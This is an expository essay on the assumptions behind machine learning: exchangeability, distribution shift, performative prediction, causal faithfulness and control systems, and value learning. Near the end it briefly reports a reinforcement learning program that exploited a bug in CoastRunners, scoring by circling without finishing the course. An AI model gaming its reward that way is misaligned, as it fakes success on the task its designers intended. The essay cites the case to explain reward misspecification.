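Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, agrees that the i.i.d. assumption is very limited. Jacob Bernoulli used it to prove the first law of large numbers, and Leibniz complained to him that probabilities change as causes change. Vovk argues that the assumption may still be a good place to start. It "can be fundamental without being all-encompassing", since researchers can first find out what is possible under it and then relax it. He admits that his views have shifted over the years and that he is still uncertain. He was impressed by how well algorithms developed under the assumption work, and by how many ways people have found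 to weaken it.

Conformal prediction, which Vovk helped to develop, is one example. It needs only exchangeability. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and an estate agent has recorded its errors on 19 houses that it wasn't trained on. If those houses and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest (ignoring ties). If the largest of the 19 recorded errors was £30,000, the agent can give a range of £30,000 either side of the predicted price, which will include the true price at least 95 per cent of the time. This works with any model, even a bad one, although a bad model will give a wide range.

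With N cases, including the new one, the method can never produce a p-value below 1/N, so the agent would need at least 99 recorded errors for a useful range at 99 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent is an average over houses, and the method could be wrong much more often about large old ones. Vovk describes a result by Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Alex Gammerman showing that a predictor which makes the full i.i.d. assumption can gain only a little over conformal prediction. For this purpose, a designer therefore loses little by assuming only exchangeability. But if house prices suddenly rise, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the old ones and the guarantee no longer holds.

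### Dependent cases and changed sources

The assumption can fail when cases depend on each other. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) studied programs that detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. Their data contained 195 recordings from only 32 people. If a researcher splits the recordings at random, the same person's voice can appear in both the training and test data, and the program can score well partly by recognizing people instead of the disease.

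They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a program scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.780 when they stopped putting the same person's recordings in both the training and test data, though they also changed how the program weighted patients and healthy people.

A second comparison changed only the split. It used 5,875 recordings from 42 patients to predict how severe their symptoms were. With a random split, the program explained about 10 per cent of the variation in severity. With a split by patient, it did slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone. A more flexible model didn't recover the lost performance in either comparison.

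The problem also affects standard benchmarks. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines the UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets that researchers use to compare methods for classifying time series. In 41 of them, the test set is not independent of the training set. In one, 67 of the 180 test series are exact copies of training series. Data on human choices have a similar problem, since one person's choices are rarely independent of each other.

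The assumption also fails when the source changes. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained networks to tell male from female students in American high-school yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The best networks had an accuracy of about 92.8 per cent on held-out portraits from the latest period in their training data, but averaged about 79 per cent on portraits from later years. The held-out test did not reveal this drop because its portraits came from the same years as the training data.

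These were convolutional networks, which rely on local details. These details distinguished men from women well within one period but changed with hairstyles and clothing. A simpler network without this built-in assumption lost only about 7 points, but started at about 69 per cent. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the assumptions that help a network most within a period can make its performance decline fastest over time, though they acknowledge that differences in network size may explain part of the result.

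Some data sources change less. In one experiment, most models trained to sort scientific papers by subject lost only about 3 points on later papers. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) also warns that such gaps can be misread, because later data may be harder, and a model that seems unable to generalize may often only be slow to adapt.

A change of place or method can have a similar effect. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026), a model's AUC fell from 0.794 on data like those it was trained on to 0.717 on an outside survey, and the share of actual cases it detected fell from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent. The survey used people's own reports of diabetes rather than laboratory tests, so some of the drop may come from a different definition of a case.

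### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A system can also change the process that generates its data. Seldin gives the example of a program that uses past data to predict congestion on a network link. If the operators reroute traffic because of the prediction, the congestion doesn't happen and the prediction is wrong. The program may have learned the old pattern perfectly, but from a time when nobody was acting on its forecasts.

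Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when developers respond by repeatedly retraining a system on the new data. In his simplest model,

average outcome = α × stable signal + β × prediction

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that the system doesn't affect. For a video site, it might be a video's quality, and β measures how much a higher predicted watch time increases actual watch time by making the site show the video more prominently.

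Suppose α is 1, the video's quality is worth 10 minutes, and β is 0.5. If the site first predicts 0 minutes, people watch for 10. After retraining, it predicts 10, and people watch for 15. Later predictions rise to 15, then 17.5, and approach 20. If β is 1.5, the predictions go from 10 to 25 to 47.5 and grow without limit. A penalty on large predictions can stop this growth. If the penalty divides each new prediction by 3, the predictions settle at about 6.7 minutes.

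These stable predictions are proportional to the video's quality, though none equals it. Hardt proves that with a suitable penalty, predictions settle in proportion to quality however strong the feedback is, provided that β is positive and the same for every video. The site would then still rank its videos correctly. If β varies between videos, the ranking can be wrong. Without a penalty, the prediction for a video with quality 10 and β = 0.5 settles at 20 minutes, while the prediction for a better video, with quality 12 and β = 0.2, settles at 15.

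For rerouted traffic, β is negative. If congestion is 10 when the forecast is 0, and 0 when the forecast is 10, retraining will alternate between the two forecasts forever, but a forecast of 5 would come true. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that accurate forecasts that allow for their own effects exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learning algorithm can find them efficiently, no matter how predictions influence outcomes.

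These forecasts are calibrated, which means that events given a probability of 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time. But Perdomo also proves that a calibrated forecast can explain none of the differences between outcomes. Suppose borrowers never default if a bank rates them as safe, but default half the time if it rates their risk at 50 per cent, because it then charges them high interest. A bank that rates everyone's risk at 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated. Its records will seem to confirm its judgement, although rating everyone as safe would have been more accurate and better for the borrowers.

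### Predicting what people will do

The philosopher Emanuele Ratti thinks the assumption raises an ethical problem when the cases are people. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti describes the expectation that the future will resemble the past as a norm, because anyone who relies on machine learning is committed to basing predictions on the past. The assumption is harmless in genetics. A program that learns where cells start copying genes can expect new DNA sequences to resemble old ones because sequences, unlike people, have no plans that this would interfere with.

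People make plans, reflect on what they have done, decide what they regret, and try to live differently. Ratti argues that a system that assumes their future will resemble the past bypasses this reflection and erodes their freedom to have an open future.

Ratti's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk. The company that makes it replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Ratti points out that both sides argued about how to measure fairness, and neither questioned whether a court should judge someone's future by what similar people did in the past. A court could instead consider whether the defendant regrets the crime, whether their plans are sincere, and what circumstances led to it, such as poverty.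 He concludes that anyone who wants to protect people's freedom to an open future should not use machine learning for some decisions, however fair the program is.

One problem with this argument is that exchangeability does not imply that individuals repeat their past behaviour. If 30 per cent of past defendants with a certain record reoffended, the assumption is that about 30 per cent of future defendants with that record will too, so the program predicts that most of them will not. This is compatible with each person making a free choice.

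Ratti's alternatives can also depend on induction. If a judge treats regret as a sign that someone won't reoffend, the judge is relying on how regretful people have behaved before. Höltgen and Williamson, who criticize claims that algorithms are objective, accept that human decision-makers also use information about other people. Replacing the program with a judge would therefore not remove the assumption, and might make it harder to examine.

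Ratti has a good reply when the court's question is not about the future. What a defendant deserves depends on what they did and how far they were to blame, which a court can judge without predicting their conduct. His argument is more convincing as an objection to turning questions of blame into questions of prediction than as an objection to induction about people.

Höltgen and Williamson give a different reason for caution. If there is no true distribution, the program has no true individual risk to discover. They cite a study of credit, rearrest and medical data in which models with nearly the same overall accuracy often made predictions for the same person that differed by 20 to 40 percentage points. A court that tells a defendant "your risk is 60 per cent" may be presenting a result of the developer's choice of model as a fact about the defendant.

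How people use a prediction also matters. Perdomo notes that many social predictions are meant to change what happens, as when a doctor predicts heart disease in order to prevent it. A school that identifies a pupil as likely to drop out, and then offers help, uses past cases to give the pupil more options. Detaining someone based on a prediction reduces their options and prevents the court from finding out whether they would have reoffended, so the program's mistakes about the people it rates most dangerous may never appear in its future training data.

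## Reading causes from correlations: the faithfulness assumption

Exchangeability lets a system expect new cases to resemble old ones. But people also want to know what would happen if they did something new, such as withdrawing a drug or raising a price. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, point out that predicting the effect of an action is a harder kind of induction, because the action changes the process that produces the cases. A learner that has seen only undisturbed cases needs to know which variables cause which, and correlations can't show this without an assumption that connects them to causes. The usual assumption has two parts, the causal Markov condition and faithfulness.

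### Causal graphs and the Markov condition

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly cause which. Zhang and Spirtes say that X directly causes Y if changing X could change the probability of Y in an experiment that held every other variable in the graph fixed. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes.

Their main example adapts one that Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills put a chemical in the blood that promotes clots, which raises the risk of thrombosis. They also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. Thrombosis can cause chest pain. The graph has five arrows:

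pill → chemical → thrombosis

pill → pregnancy → thrombosis

thrombosis → chest pain

The causal Markov condition is the assumption that variables with no causal connection in the graph are statistically independent. More exactly, once we know a variable's direct causes, learning about anything it doesn't affect gives us no further information about the variable. For example, if a doctor already knows whether a woman has thrombosis, learning whether she takes the pill should not change the doctor's estimate of her chance of chest pain. The condition is plausible only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables. If the graph left out the pill, the chemical and pregnancy would be correlated even though the graph showed no causal connection between them.

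The Markov condition implies that every correlation has a causal explanation. If X and Y are correlated, then X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. But a learner can't use the condition to interpret a missing correlation. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables doesn't require any of them to be independent, so it is compatible with any data.

Faithfulness is the assumption that variables are independent only where the causal graph requires it, so causal connections show up as dependence. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation".

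### How an algorithm draws the arrows

The PC algorithm, a standard method from 1991, starts with a link between every pair of variables. For each pair, it looks for other variables that account for the correlation. The pill and thrombosis are correlated in the whole population, but not among women with the same level of the chemical and the same pregnancy status, so the algorithm deletes the link between them. If two variables are independent to begin with, it deletes their link immediately.

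Next, the algorithm looks for pairs of variables that are linked to a third variable but not to each other, such as the chemical and pregnancy, which are both linked to thrombosis. The algorithm finds that the chemical and pregnancy are independent among women who make the same choice about the pill, without also holding thrombosis status fixed. Holding it fixed would make the two variables correlated. Among women with thrombosis, those without the chemical are more likely to be pregnant, because something must have caused the clot. This pattern occurs when both arrows point at the third variable, so the algorithm draws arrows from the chemical and from pregnancy to thrombosis.

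The chemical and chest pain are independent among women with the same thrombosis status, so the arrows linking them to thrombosis can't both point at it. The arrow from the chemical does, so the other must run from thrombosis to chest pain. The algorithm can't orient the two links to the pill, because three different graphs fit the data equally well, but all three give the same prediction of how preventing thrombosis would affect chest pain.

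The algorithm relies on faithfulness each time it deletes a link, because it treats the absence of a correlation as the absence of a direct cause.

### Two effects that cancel

Exercise burns calories, but it can also make people eat more. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, uses this as a simple example of how faithfulness can fail. Let X be the amount someone exercises, M the amount they eat and Y the weight they gain, all in arbitrary units and measured from the average:

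M = 2X + noise

Y = −X + 0.5M + noise

One more unit of exercise directly reduces weight by 1. It also leads the person to eat 2 more units of food, each of which adds 0.5. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = 0.5 × (noise in M) + (noise in Y)

X has disappeared, so exercise and weight are uncorrelated however much data the learner has.

Suppose X and the two noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1. The correlation is then 0.89 between exercise and food, 0.20 between food and weight, and zero between exercise and weight. Among people who eat the same amount, however, exercise and weight have a correlation of −0.41. The PC algorithm deletes the link between X and Y because of the zero. It didn't need to compare people who eat the same amount to find this independence, so it points both remaining arrows at M:

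X → M ← Y

According to this graph, neither exercise nor eating affects weight, and gaining weight makes people eat more. A health app that relied on it would tell users that eating less won't help them lose weight.

No independence test on these three variables can expose the mistake. If the noise follows a bell curve, the false equation M = 2X + 0.4Y + noise, with suitable variances, produces the same distribution of data as the true equations. Faithfulness selects the false graph, which is simpler because it has two arrows instead of three. Zhang and Spirtes note that a faithful graph, where one exists, is always simpler than any other that fits equally well, so one can read faithfulness as a preference for simple causal explanations.

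### Is an exact balance improbable?

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. The three coefficients in the example, 2, −1 and 0.5, are a point in three-dimensional space. The effects cancel only where the direct effect equals minus the product of the other two coefficients. These points form a surface with no volume, which mathematicians call a set of measure zero. If the coefficients came from a smooth probability distribution, the probability of landing exactly on this surface would be zero.

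In *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, Weinberger (2017) compares this to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a line on a dartboard. The probability of hitting the line depends partly on how the thrower aims, so the line's lack of area doesn't by itself make a hit improbable.

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, points out that rational numbers, such as 2 and 1/2, also have measure zero among the real numbers, but people use them constantly because they don't choose numbers at random. Andersen argues that evolution doesn't set causal strengths at random either. Even if every value had been equally likely at first, organisms with badly balanced internal processes would have died, and those in which opposing effects cancelled would have left more offspring.

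Andersen's example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the salinity of the water can change greatly between tides. These changes affect the slugs' cells in several ways, but two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the internal balance steady. Over the range of conditions in which the slugs live, external and internal salinity are therefore independent, although a chain of causes connects them. Biologists know to look for a mechanism because they already know that salt matters to slugs, but a learner that had only the correlations would conclude that there was no causal connection.

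Weinberger's 2017 paper describes such cases as selection bias. The strengths of the causal effects in each organism depend on its biology and affect whether it survives. Researchers who study only living organisms have selected those in which the effects happened to balance. If the data also included organisms that died, the effects would not cancel on average and the correlation would reappear.

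This reply preserves faithfulness for a population that includes the dead, but a learner usually has data only from survivors, so the missing correlation can still mislead it. Weinberger accepts that faithfulness sometimes fails. The argument is meant to let researchers defend the assumption in a particular case by asking which variables their model omits, instead of guessing how often effects cancel.

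People can also create a balance deliberately. Weinberger discusses Daniel Steel's example of a city that improves its roads and expects faster driving to cause more deaths. The city hires just enough police to offset the increase, so the road improvements have no net effect on deaths. Weinberger replies that the model should include the city's decision. If the city could also have hired nobody, the improvements and the deaths would be correlated across all its possible decisions. This reply has the same limitation as the argument about survivors, because a learner may have data only from cities that made the balancing decision.

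### Effects that nearly cancel

A learner with limited data can go wrong even when the balance isn't exact. If the direct effect of exercise on weight is −0.95 instead of −1, exercise and weight have a correlation of about 0.045. With 1,000 people, a standard significance test would miss this correlation about 70 per cent of the time, and the algorithm would then delete the link as before. With 10,000 people, the test would nearly always detect the correlation.

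However, no sample size is large enough for every case, because the effects could always be closer to cancelling. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), Zhang and Spirtes therefore proposed a stronger assumption, called strong faithfulness. It requires every correlation to exceed some threshold in size unless the graph forces it to be zero. Under this assumption, a researcher can in principle choose a sample size that limits the probability of error in the worst case. Ordinary faithfulness gives no such limit when the order of the variables is unknown.

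Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, measured how much this stronger assumption excludes. They generated random causal graphs and drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. The table shows results for sparse graphs of ten variables, with an average of two links per variable. The threshold an algorithm needs falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases, which gives the approximate sample sizes in the middle column.

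| Threshold | Approximate number of cases | Share of graphs that violate strong faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | About 70% |

The shares are so large partly because there are so many correlations to check. Ten variables form 45 pairs. For each pair, an algorithm can compare cases that match on any of the 256 subsets of the other eight variables, which makes 11,520 correlations. A graph violates strong faithfulness if even one correlation that should differ from zero is too close to it. The shares rise further in larger or denser graphs.

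Some violations come from weak arrows, which may not matter much in practice. Uhler and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with every arrow's strength, positive or negative, at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size. This helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, where strong effects can cancel along many routes. The PC algorithm doesn't need all of the correlations, but when the researchers checked only those needed to decide which links to keep, the share of violations fell only slightly.

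A single failure may affect only one or two arrows, so these results don't mean that the algorithm gets 90 per cent of graphs completely wrong. The shares would also be lower if strong effects were more common than an even distribution implies. But the result is a serious problem for the measure-zero defence, which relies on a smooth distribution of causal strengths, because near-cancellation is common under one such distribution. *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) studies how several independence tests can also fail together when data are finite.

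Knowing the order of events would help a great deal. Uhler and colleagues explain that in a three-variable graph, the learner then only has to test each possible arrow separately. If a designer knows that exercise comes before eating and eating before weight gain, the algorithm can test whether exercise and weight gain are correlated among people who eat the same amount. It would find the correlation of −0.41 and keep the arrow from exercise to weight gain. The designer then relies on an assumption about time, which is often much easier to justify than faithfulness.

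### Which failures leave a trace

Faithfulness describes how data relate to a causal graph that the learner doesn't know. Zhang and Spirtes show in their 2008 paper that part of this assumption is still testable if the Markov condition holds, because a learner can discover when the data are not faithful to any graph.

In one of their examples, a right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and pressing with either hand sets off the bomb. But the bite makes no difference to whether the bomb explodes, because he would have pressed the detonator anyway.

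The PC algorithm would find that the bite and the explosion are independent. It would then point both arrows at the choice of hand, as though the explosion had caused it. But if that were true, the bite and the explosion would be correlated among cases where he used the same hand, and they are independent there too. No causal graph is faithful to both independences, so the learner can detect that faithfulness has failed.

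Zhang and Spirtes divide the part of faithfulness that the PC algorithm needs into two conditions. Under adjacency-faithfulness, directly linked variables remain correlated whatever else the learner takes into account, which justifies deleting links between variables that don't. Orientation-faithfulness justifies the directions of the arrows. Zhang and Spirtes prove that if the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness hold, a learner can detect any failure of orientation-faithfulness.

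The test is to find every group of variables that makes the two outer variables in a triple independent. If the middle variable belongs to some of these groups but not others, orientation-faithfulness has failed. Conservative PC, a modified version of the algorithm, then leaves the direction undecided. In simulations by Joseph Ramsey, it was almost as fast as the original and significantly more accurate with moderate amounts of data, even when faithfulness held. The extra check also catches cases in which the data are too weak to determine the direction.

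Some failures of adjacency-faithfulness are detectable too. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings with probability 0.2 if they match and 0.8 if they don't. Neither coin alone is correlated with the bell, so an algorithm that tested only pairs of variables would delete every link. But the two coins together affect the bell, and no graph is faithful to this pattern.

The exercise example is different because its data are faithful to the wrong graph. Zhang and Spirtes prove that every undetectable failure involves causal influences that cancel within a triangle, a set of three variables that are all directly linked to one another. The proof also assumes that the true graph has no arrow that could be removed without violating the Markov condition. Recording an extra variable can break the triangle. If the data also included calories burned, as the step between exercise and weight,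 the same cancellation would become detectable. A designer who worries about undetectable cancellations therefore has a reason to measure intermediate steps. The theorem also implies that undetectable failures are less likely in sparse graphs, which have fewer triangles.

Common defences of faithfulness don't support the testable part of the assumption. For instance, the preference for simpler graphs applies only if some graph is faithful to the data. Zhang and Spirtes conclude that designers should test the part they can and assume only the rest.

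### Systems that hold something steady

A control system keeps some quantity close to a target despite outside influences. Examples include a thermostat, a car's cruise control and the processes that keep a mammal's body temperature nearly constant. Kennaway argues that such systems remove the correlations that causal discovery depends on.

His simplest simulation has a controlled variable P, an action O by the controller, and a disturbance D. In a car, P could be the speed, O the push from the engine, and D the effect of hills and wind. The equations are

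P = O + D

rate of change of O = k(R − P)

R is the target, which Kennaway set to zero, and k is how strongly the controller reacts. With k at 100, the controller corrects an error in about a hundredth of a second, while the disturbance takes about a second to change much. Kennaway ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds and found these correlations:

| Variables | Direct causal connection | Correlation |
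|---|---|---|
| Action and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Action and disturbance | None | −0.999 |

Successive readings in the simulation are not independent, so Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The two direct connections are therefore undetectable. The near-perfect correlation is between two variables that affect each other only through P, even though neither has a detectable correlation with P. The deletion step of the PC algorithm, if applied to these figures, would leave only a link between the engine and the hill, with the car's speed connected to nothing.

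The controller senses only P, not the disturbance. It keeps adjusting its action until P returns to the target, so the action almost exactly opposes the disturbance. The small errors remaining in P determine how fast the action changes, not how large it is. A quantity that stays within limits has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change, because it rises through any given level about as often as it falls through it.

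Someone who could measure the whole disturbance would notice that it and the action always add up to P, but people can rarely measure everything that affects a system. Kennaway ran another simulation in which an unmeasured part accounted for a tenth of the disturbance's variance. The sum of the action and the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with P. This correlation weakens as the controller improves.

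Kennaway's correlations stay near zero when the settings change, as long as the controller is much faster than the disturbance. They don't depend on a precise match between two coefficients, so the measure-zero defence doesn't apply.

Control systems fall outside the PC algorithm's official scope, as Kennaway acknowledges. The action affects P and P affects the action, and the causal graphs described above don't allow loops. But control systems are very common in biology and the social sciences, and a researcher with only observational data may not know that one is present.

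Zhang and Spirtes consider a thermostat. They avoid the feedback loop by using separate variables for the furnace and the temperature at each moment, and they classify the resulting failure of faithfulness as detectable. Kennaway replies that two of his other simulated systems violate the triangle condition, and concludes that Zhang and Spirtes's test would miss the failure. But their theorem shows only that every undetectable failure involves a triangle, so some failures that involve triangles might still be detectable. Kennaway has shown that the theorem doesn't guarantee detection for these systems, which is enough to make relying on the test risky.

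### Choosing the right time scale

Weinberger (2023) agrees that control systems often violate faithfulness, and that these violations differ from those caused by cancelling paths. He argues that the violations still don't undermine causal models, as long as each model describes the system at a suitable time scale.

The paper's example is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. If the workload changes briefly, so does the engine's speed, but the governor soon restores it. Suppose this takes 100 time steps. A graph with separate variables for every step would contain a chain of arrows from the workload at step 0 to the speed at step 100, but the two would be uncorrelated, which violates faithfulness.

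Weinberger points out that researchers would not normally use this graph. A short-term model includes the effect of the disturbance and the feedback that corrects it. A long-term model describes the engine after it has settled and correctly leaves out the brief disturbance, which no longer affects the speed. Similarly, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat does not affect the room's long-run temperature. The two models can have arrows in opposite directions. In the short term, the engine's speed changes the angle of the governor's arms, but in the settled state the angle helps determine the speed.

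Weinberger goes further and suggests that such failures help make causal knowledge possible. If every small disturbance kept affecting everything else, people could never isolate the few causes that matter to a long-term outcome. Feedback removes most of these influences, so a simple model can describe a complicated system.

This is a good defence of causal models, but it is less useful to a learner that has to find the right model from data. In Andersen's example, a process returns to balance within 50 milliseconds, but an instrument records it only every 500 milliseconds. The data would never show the process recovering, and researchers who don't know how fast it recovers can't tell that they are sampling too slowly. The slow data would support a correct long-term model, but a designer who mistook that model for a short-term one would conclude that the controller does nothing.

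Faster sampling doesn't always solve the problem either. When Kennaway made the disturbance change ten times faster than the controller could respond, the action and the controlled variable were still uncorrelated. To find the connection, a learner would have to study how the variables change from moment to moment instead of comparing their simultaneous values.

### Effects that change direction

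*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) argues that correlations can also vanish in systems where the effect of one variable on another changes direction. In its toy example, having more predators increases the growth of their prey in one phase of an ecosystem's cycle and reduces it in the other. If the system spends equal time in each phase, data from the whole cycle may show almost no relationship between the two.

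Suppose the effect is +1 in one phase and −1 in the other. The average effect is zero if the system spends equal time in each, 0.1 if the split is 55 to 45, and 0.6 if it is 80 to 20. So the correlation disappears only when the time is split fairly evenly. The paper argues that this can happen without fine-tuning causal strengths, because many systems naturally oscillate or move between states. It concedes that exact independence is probably rare, but a very weak correlation causes the same problem in a finite sample.

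The argument shows that the mechanism is possible, but the paper doesn't measure how common it is in real systems. A learner may also have other ways to detect the mechanism. In the example with effects of +1 and −1, unusually high or low predator numbers would make prey growth more variable without changing its average, so a test that isn't limited to correlation could find a connection. If the learner knew which phase each observation came from, it could analyse the phases separately.

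The paper considers two remedies for a hidden phase. Models that include time delays can separate some effects that cancel when a learner combines all the data, but they still average over hidden states. Convergent cross mapping uses the recent history of one variable to reconstruct the state of the whole system. It then checks whether times with similar histories of that variable also have similar histories of the other. If they do, the two variables are probably causally connected, even if their overall correlation is weak.

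### When success looks like indifference

To a system that learns about people, someone who succeeds in keeping something steady may look indifferent to it. This is an inference from Kennaway's result, and none of these papers tests it.

A parent who wants to be home by six every evening might leave work earlier when traffic is bad. Arrival time is departure time plus journey time, which has the same form as Kennaway's equation P = O + D. If the parent judges the traffic well, departure times will closely follow traffic conditions, while arrival times will hardly vary and will correlate with almost nothing. A system that used the strongest correlations to infer what the parent cares about would pick traffic, and might treat arrival time as unimportant. It could then suggest a later meeting on a day with light traffic, since the parent often leaves late then.

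The more reliably the parent arrives on time, the less evidence the correlations contain. A parent who was often late would arrive at varying times, and the system might notice that late arrivals led to apologies or changes of plan. But a steady outcome alone doesn't show that someone cares about it, because perhaps nothing disturbs it. The system also needs evidence of a disturbance that should have changed the outcome and an action that prevented the change. Even then, the parent might be following a court order or a childminder's closing time, so working out what a person wants needs further assumptions.

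### What intervention can settle

If observation can't distinguish between two graphs, an experiment sometimes can. In the exercise example, the true equation for weight is Y = −X + 0.5M + noise, while the false graph corresponds to M = 2X + 0.4Y + noise. They give these predictions:

| Experiment | True graph | False graph |
|---|---|---|
| Raise exercise by 1 | Food rises by 2, weight stays the same | Food rises by 2, weight stays the same |
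| Raise food by 1 | Weight rises by 0.5 | Weight stays the same |
| Raise weight by 1 | Food stays the same | Food rises by 0.4 |
| Keep food fixed and raise exercise by 1 | Weight falls by 1 | Weight stays the same |

Changing exercise alone doesn't reveal the mistake, because its two effects still cancel. The experimenter has to change food or weight directly, or prevent food from responding to exercise.

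Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, turn this idea into a general method. They use hard interventions, which set a variable's value and cut it off from its usual causes. Knocking out a gene is a hard intervention, while partly suppressing it is a soft one. They describe a case with the same structure as the exercise example, in which gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, which compensates for the direct effect.

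Their method first intervenes on each variable alone and records what changes. In the exercise example, changing X affects M, and changing M affects Y. These results imply that X is connected to Y through M, even though changing X alone left Y the same. The method then tests each possible direct arrow by fixing the other variables that might be direct causes and intervening again. With M fixed, changing X changes Y, so the method keeps the direct arrow from X to Y.

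This still requires a form of faithfulness, but a much weaker one. Mazaheri and colleagues assume that an intervention changes any variable it can reach only by a direct arrow. Effects can't cancel in that case, because there is only one route. In the linear models they analyse, the assumption holds as long as no single arrow is too weak. If strengths are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a graph with ten arrows has about a 10 per cent chance of containing one weaker than 0.01. Uhler and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of similar graphs violated strong faithfulness at the same threshold, although the threshold there doesn't apply to quite the same quantity.

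Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on simulated graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows. When it could fix as many variables as it needed and each intervention shifted its target by ten standard deviations, it made about four errors per graph. When interventions shifted their targets by only one standard deviation, it did about as well as methods that rely on independence tests. In simulations where effects cancelled, the independence-test methods made about 15 to 19 errors, while the new method recovered most of the graph.

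The number of experiments grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, and some experiments may have to fix nearly all the variables at once. If researchers can intervene on only one variable at a time, they can't tell whether A affects C only through B or directly as well. Independence tests can then help with the remaining uncertain arrows. The method also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. Mazaheri and colleagues acknowledge that hard interventions are often impossible or unethical in environmental and social science.

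Control systems also complicate experiments. An experimenter who tries to set a controlled variable either overpowers the controller, which may then behave abnormally, or adds another disturbance for it to correct. Kennaway gives the example of a candle placed near a thermostat. The thermostat reduces the heating, so the rest of the room gets colder, and someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a sensor that detects candles.

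But an experimenter can also use the controller's resistance as evidence. Kennaway describes the Test for the Controlled Variable, in which the experimenter disturbs something that ought to move. If it stays nearly constant while something else changes to oppose the disturbance, a control system is probably at work. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the controller to counteract.

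For people, disturbing a variable is usually more acceptable than forcing it to take a particular value, and ordinary life supplies many disturbances. When a road closes, a system could check whether a parent leaves work earlier and still gets home by six. That would be better evidence about what the parent is keeping steady than months of correlations from normal days.

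## Separating what people want from how well they choose

A parent who leaves work early in heavy traffic may want to be home by six, or may only be obeying a court order. A system can't choose between such explanations without assuming something about how people's wishes lead to their behaviour. This is a central problem for value learning, which uses people's behaviour, choices or statements to infer what they want so that a system can act on it.

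In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a numerical description of an agent's preferences, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Designers often write the wrong one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, so it never finished the course. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

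When a program has to outperform people or work somewhere new, researchers prefer to have it learn a reward function rather than imitate people. A program that copied a driver's route would also copy the wrong turns, but a program given the destination could find a better route.

### What stays unknown even if people choose perfectly

Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because the person's order of preference stays the same.

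Rewards that cancel over time create a more serious ambiguity. Suppose a learner adds 5 points to a delivery driver's reward for turning towards a depot and subtracts 5 for leaving it. If the driver always leaves before the end of the day, the daily total is unchanged, so the original and adjusted reward functions explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to an adjustment of this kind. Observing the driver in more environments can help. If a road closure meant that the turn no longer led to the depot, the two reward functions would predict different choices.

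*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that economists and machine-learning researchers use different assumptions to get a single answer. Sometimes a researcher can treat the reward as known and infer beliefs instead. For example, a player serving in a game presumably values a win at 1 and a loss at 0, so the player's choices reveal what they expect to happen.

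All these methods assume that people choose perfectly or make errors of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn without knowing how well the person chooses.

### Why any reward fits the behaviour

They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The planner p is the process, however flawed, that turns R into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

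p(R) = π

Any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so the problem they describe doesn't come from a shortage of data.

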